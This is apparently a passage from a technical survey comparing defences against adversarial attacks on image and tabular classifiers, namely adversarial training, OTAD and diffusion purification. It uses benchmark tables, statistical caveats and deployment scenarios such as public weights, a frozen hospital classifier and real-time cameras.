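| What it changes | The training loss | The training attacks | How the system computes a representation | The input |
| Retraining the classifier | Yes | Yes, or fine-tuning | Not always | No |
| Data and models needed | Labelled training data | Labelled training data, sometimes an attack network | Stored training inputs and representations, usually a search network | A generative model of similar inputs |
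| Cost in training | About 1.2 times PGD training per epoch, and up to four times as many epochs | About six times adversarial training for the two best methods of 2026 | Ordinary training, plus the search network and CIP-net | None if a suitable generative model exists, otherwise high |
| Cost in use | None | None | 2 to 11 seconds per image with the solver, about 0.01 with CIP-net | 0.2 to about 50 seconds per image |
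| Clean accuracy | 3 to 6 points below PGD training | Sometimes above ordinary adversarial training, sometimes below | Close to the undefended network if the search works well | Usually lower, by 6 points for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 |
| Dependence on the training attack | High | High | None | Low for DiffPure, high for purifiers trained on attacks |

OTAD can reuse an ordinary trained network if it is a residual network or transformer and the builder can read its hidden representations. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) describes diffusion-based purification as needing neither new training nor the classifier's training data. This holds if someone has already trained a diffusion model on similar inputs, which is likely for photographs but unlikely for most other data.

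### OTAD's comparison on CIFAR-10

Gai and colleagues tested OTAD, purifiers and adversarial training on the same task, with 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and an L2 limit of 0.5. OTAD-T and the purifiers used the same vision transformer. The adversarially trained networks in the table are ResNet-18s, which did better than transformers trained the same way. The strongest of these used TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs both the network's weights and the images during training. The PGD column uses BPDA for defences without a usable gradient.

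| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTAD-T with the solver | 91.2% | 86.1% | – |
| OTAD-T with CIP-net | 91.1% | 85.8% | 76.3% |
| DiffPure | 88.1% | 83.5% | 74.3% |
| TRADES with AWP, trained in L2 | 89.4% | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| TRADES with AWP, trained in L∞ | 89.7% | 67.1% | 62.5% |
| SOC+ (1-Lipschitz network) | 77.8% | 45.9% | 41.8% |

OTAD's two-point lead over DiffPure under AutoAttack could easily be chance. Suppose exactly one of the two defences was right on 200 of the 1,000 images, OTAD on 110 and DiffPure on 90. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time.

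OTAD's lead also disappears when the methods are compared by how much accuracy they lose under attack. AutoAttack lowered OTAD's accuracy by 14.8 points and DiffPure's by 13.8, so OTAD's higher score comes from making fewer mistakes on unattacked images. That is useful to a user, but it isn't evidence that OTAD resists attacks better.

The tests were probably too weak for both defences. BPDA is a weak test of diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure. Gai and colleagues describe using AutoAttack's standard version, which doesn't average gradients over random draws, and mention no separate procedure for DiffPure. Even with averaging, AutoAttack may not be the strongest test. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), a purification paper, tested DiffPure with exact, averaged gradients at an L2 limit of 1 and reported 63.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and 60.8% under PGD.

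Attacks designed for each defence affect the comparison more than any of these details. OTAD-T's accuracy fell to 9.5% when Gai and colleagues attacked its neighbour search at the same limit of 0.5. DiffPure's fell to 40.6% under DiffHammer, but that test used an L∞ limit and a different classifier. Nobody seems to have run the strongest known attack on each defence at the same limit. The *AMRM-Pure* result suggests that DiffPure would be more accurate in such a test, since it kept about 60% accuracy at twice the L2 limit. However, its classifier was a much larger network and the attack wasn't DiffHammer.

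The comparison shows how much adversarial training depends on the norm. TRADES with AWP scored 62.5% against AutoAttack when trained in L∞ and 71.7% when trained in L2. Most of the apparent advantage of OTAD and DiffPure over the L∞ version therefore disappears if the builder knows which norm the attacker will use.

### Why SAT's scores don't fit in this table

The SAT experiments used L∞ limits, mostly 8/255, and the OTAD comparison used an L2 limit of 0.5. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids. On a CIFAR-10 image, the L∞ limit of 8/255 allows a change with an L2 length of up to 1.74. The L2 limit of 0.5 allows an attacker to change a single value by half of its range, which the L∞ limit forbids, but an attacker who changes all the values equally can change each by only 2.3 levels on the 0–255 scale.

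The choice of limit can affect a score more than the choice of defence. *RobustBench* lists two WideResNet-34-10 networks trained with AWP, one with 56.2% robust accuracy in L∞ and the other with 73.7% in L2. SAT's 50.7% under AutoAttack came from the same architecture in L∞, so the gap between it and OTAD's 76.3% would largely reflect the different limits. A fair test would retrain SAT with L2 attacks at 0.5, then run the same attacks on both defences with the same images.

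### What adversarial training achieves in 2026

These were the most robust networks in RobustBench's model collection as of May 2026.

| Dataset and limit | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.6% | 59.7% |

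The CIFAR leaders were trained on many extra images generated by diffusion models. At the limit used in the OTAD comparison, the L2 leader is 8.7 points more robust than OTAD-T with CIP-net and 4.4 points more accurate on clean images. It is also a far larger network than a ResNet-18, but size doesn't fully explain its lead. A ResNet-18 trained with generated images has 90.6% clean and 76.2% robust accuracy, nearly the same as OTAD. The adversarially trained baselines that OTAD beat did not have this extra data.

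RobustBench excludes defences with random steps, such as DiffPure, and those with an optimisation loop, such as OTAD's solver, because such features often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. It also accepts results from attacks stronger than AutoAttack, which probably explains why the MeanSparse network, near the top of the L2 list, has 87.3% robust accuracy in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) but 84.3% in the May tables. A three-point correction to an ordinary deterministic network is another reason not to rely on a two-point lead.

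Bunzel notes that the latest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so stronger networks may exist that nobody has submitted. Room for improvement in L∞ may be limited. Bartoldson et al., who trained the CIFAR-10 leader, predict in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much compute and data go into training. They estimate that human accuracy would level off there too, because some attacked images no longer show their original class.

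### The case for retraining

Adversarial training keeps more accuracy than purification when the attacker knows everything about the defence. Collaert and colleagues say this in their FlowPure paper, although they didn't test adversarial training themselves. RobustBench allows a rough comparison because it includes WideResNet-28-10 networks, the type they used as their classifier. The attacks on both defences below have an L∞ limit of 8/255.

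| Dataset | Defence | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 92.2% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian FlowPure | 89.6% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 73.9% | 39.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian FlowPure | 60.8% | 16.1% |

The robust scores come from AutoAttack for the trained networks and from DiffHammer for FlowPure. A better attack would probably lower the trained networks' scores a little, but by much less than the gaps of 23 to 25 points.

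The table also weakens a common argument for purification, that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel did find that robust networks had lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones of the same architecture, by an average of 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 in L2, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 in L∞, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. But DiffPure lowered the CIFAR-100 classifier's clean accuracy by 19 points, from 80.7% to 61.7%, and Gaussian FlowPure lowered it by 20.

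On ImageNet, *NADD* reports 44.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ limit of 4/255 and calls this a record for both purification and adversarial training. RobustBench lists many adversarially trained networks above that score, up to 59.7%, so the record doesn't hold for adversarial training in general. Some of the difference may come from the classifiers, since the top network is a large transformer.

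### The case for purification

The best argument for purification is that a defender rarely knows the attack in advance. Adversarial training covers one norm and one range of perturbation sizes, and changing either means retraining the network. DiffPure is trained without any attacks. In the OTAD comparison, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 11.8 points higher than that of the best network trained for a norm other than the attack's, though a stronger attack on DiffPure would reduce that margin.

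The same purifier can also protect several classifiers, and the builder can replace it without changing them. This matters if the classifiers belong to someone else, or if retraining them would mean repeating a long approval process.

When the attacker didn't know about the purifier, deterministic FlowPure was more accurate under PGD than any adversarially trained network on the leaderboard is under attack. The case for choosing it on this basis depends on how likely the attacker is to remain unaware of the purifier.

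### Combining the two

Purification changes the input and adversarial training changes the classifier, so a developer can use both. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of attacks on purifiers based on image compression, notes that purification should work regardless of how robust the classifier is.

The few studies that combine purification with another defence have encouraging results, but none of them uses SAT or OTAD. *AMRM-Pure* reports that a version of its purifier with adversarial training was the most robust of the methods it compared in L2. *TARO*, which purifies by optimising the image at several noise levels, became more robust when combined with a model trained on adversarial examples. However, adversarial training makes the defence depend on the attacks in its training data, which removes one of the main reasons for choosing purification.

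Diffusion models can also generate extra training images, which the RobustBench leaders use. This may be the most effective combination so far. The diffusion model runs only before training, so the finished classifier runs at normal speed and remains easy to test.

MixedNUTS, another option on the leaderboard, mixes the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one without further training. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy is 83.1% on clean images, 7.9 points above the leader's, and 41.8% under attack, 0.9 points below the leader's.

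Adding a second purifier is less promising. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that adversarial examples made against one purifier often work against others, and that robust classifiers also share weaknesses. A purifier and a robust classifier may have less overlap in the images they fail on, but their losses of clean accuracy could add up. If DiffPure reduced the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by 5.8 points, as it did for the ordinary network, that accuracy would fall from 92.2% to 86.4%. The builder should therefore test the classifier alone, the purifier with an ordinary classifier, and both defences together, attacking the whole system each time.

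### A classifier with public weights

Suppose a company plans to publish an image classifier's weights and also run the classifier as a service. Anyone with the weights can compute the classifier's gradients. The company could publish a robust network, or it could publish an ordinary one and use a secret purifier on the images sent to its own service.

The decision depends on the probability q that an attacker knows about the purifier. Using the CIFAR-10 scores for WideResNet-28-10, Gaussian FlowPure's expected robust accuracy is

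$$88.8\,(1-q) + 43.1\,q$$

in per cent. This beats the adversarially trained network's 67.7% as long as q is below about 46%. For deterministic FlowPure, which drops from 92.2% to 1.2%, the threshold is 27%. If the attacker can submit the same image ten times and needs only one success, Gaussian FlowPure's scores become 72.8% and 21.9%, and its threshold falls to 10%.

These thresholds favour purification because they assume that the unaware attacker uses PGD. Deterministic FlowPure did much worse against other attacks, even when the attacker didn't know about it. The use of a purifier is also hard to keep secret. An attacker who only suspects that the defence is a diffusion purifier can build adversarial examples against a public one, and these may transfer.

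The company should publish an adversarially trained network. People who download the weights then get the protection, which they wouldn't get from a private purifier. The best starting point is a current RobustBench recipe that trains on generated images. A transport term is worth adding only if it improves on that recipe under AutoAttack, and SAT has not yet beaten even TRADES in a controlled comparison.

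### A frozen third-party classifier

A hospital that licenses a diagnostic image classifier may not be allowed or able to retrain it, which rules out SAT and distributional training. OTAD needs the classifier's hidden representations and a set of training images, so the hospital cannot use it either if the service returns only labels or probabilities.

Purification is the remaining choice, and a random diffusion purifier is safer than a deterministic one because the builder can't be sure which attack to expect. The diffusion model should be trained on images similar to those it will purify. A model trained on holiday photographs could remove an unusual detail from an X-ray as if it were noise. The builder should set the amount of noise by measuring clean accuracy on local data separately for each class, since average accuracy can stay high even when accuracy on a rare diagnosis falls.

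The builder should plan for the robust accuracy measured when the attacker targets the whole system. On CIFAR-10 that means expecting around 40%, compared with nearly 90% against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Limiting how often a user can resubmit the same image would also help.

For a standard task, the builder is often better off replacing the classifier instead. RobustBench provides downloadable ImageNet networks with up to 59.7% robust accuracy, about 15 points more than *NADD* reports for its purifier at the same limit. Replacement makes less sense if the licensed classifier is much more accurate on the actual task or has regulatory approval. But a purifier changes the classifier's input, so the hospital would need to check whether any approval still applies.

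### A small biological or tabular dataset

The best evidence for OTAD comes from outside image classification. Gai and colleagues tested it on sorting mouse retina cells into seven types using measurements of 500 genes. OTAD classified 86.6% of the unattacked cells correctly, compared with 81.6% for PGD training. Under PGD with BPDA at an L2 limit of 1, its accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 67.9% for PGD training.

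OTAD also avoids its worst known weakness here, because it finds neighbours by L2 distance instead of using a search network that could be attacked. An attacker can still try to perturb a cell enough to change its nearest neighbours.

OTAD's six-point lead may not hold against a better-trained baseline or a stronger attack. Gai and colleagues describe training their adversarial baselines with L∞ attacks on every dataset except the wine data discussed below, so the baseline for the retina cells was apparently trained for the wrong norm. On CIFAR-10, switching PGD training to L2 raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 62.4% to 66.3%, but lowered a vision transformer's from 63.4% to 61.4%. A gain like the ResNet-18's would remove most of OTAD's lead. The attack used in the retina comparison was also much weaker than Square Attack when Gai and colleagues tested OTAD on MNIST.

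Gai and colleagues left out purification because they consider it hard to train a generative model on data like the retina cells. That is plausible because the measurements are noisy and have missing values, but the dataset isn't small. It has 65,697 training cells, while CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough to train a good diffusion model of small pictures. A purifier might therefore work on the retina cells, but nobody appears to have tried one.

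Their other dataset really is small. It has 1,279 red wines for training, each with 11 chemical measurements and a quality score to predict. The table shows mean squared error, so lower is better.

| L2 limit | No defence | Adversarial training | OTAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.507 | 0.408 | 0.444 |
| 0.2 | 0.603 | 0.440 | 0.464 |
| 0.5 | 0.871 | 0.544 | 0.519 |

Adversarial training with attacks of size 0.2 had lower error than OTAD against attacks up to that size, but OTAD had lower error at size 0.5. OTAD did better on most of the other error measures, though the attack was not adapted to it.

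For data of this kind, the builder should train an adversarial baseline in the correct norm and then try OTAD with plain L2 search. OTAD is worth the effort only if the ten nearest training examples usually share the test example's label, which is quick to check. The final choice should depend on results under Square Attack and a direct attack on the neighbours. With a few hundred test examples, the builder should ignore a lead of two or three points.

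### A system with a tight time limit

A camera that takes 30 pictures per second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. *NADD* reports the following times for purifying one ImageNet picture on an H100, a fast data-centre graphics card. The multi-step purifier is the one from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*.

| Purifier | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| NADD | 1.08 |
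| DiffPure | 4.13 |
| Multi-step purifier, one run | 15.88 |
| Multi-step purifier, eight runs | 46.98 |

Even the fastest of these would fall 32 pictures behind while cleaning one. Huang and colleagues report 0.2 seconds for their purifier, which is still six times too slow. They also measured about 53 seconds for DiffPure, compared with 4 seconds here, so a builder has to time any purifier on the hardware that will run it.

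Simple transformations such as JPEG compression are fast enough, but *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* found that they lose most of their benefit once the attacker adapts. OTAD with CIP-net takes about 14 milliseconds, so it would fit if the device has enough memory for the stored images and the attacker can't access the search network.

Adversarial training is the clear choice under a time limit, since it adds no step when the system is running. The limit can still reduce robustness by forcing the builder to use a smaller network. Against L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the best ResNet-18 in RobustBench's collection has 58.5% robust accuracy, 15 points less than the best model overall.

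Purification could still be useful if the system applied it only to suspicious images. If a fast detector flagged 3% of images and each took 1.08 seconds to purify, purification would add an average of about 32 milliseconds per image. But each flagged image would still be delayed by about a second, and an attacker could slow the whole system down by deliberately triggering the detector. This arrangement suits a service that checks uploaded photos better than a camera that has to react immediately.
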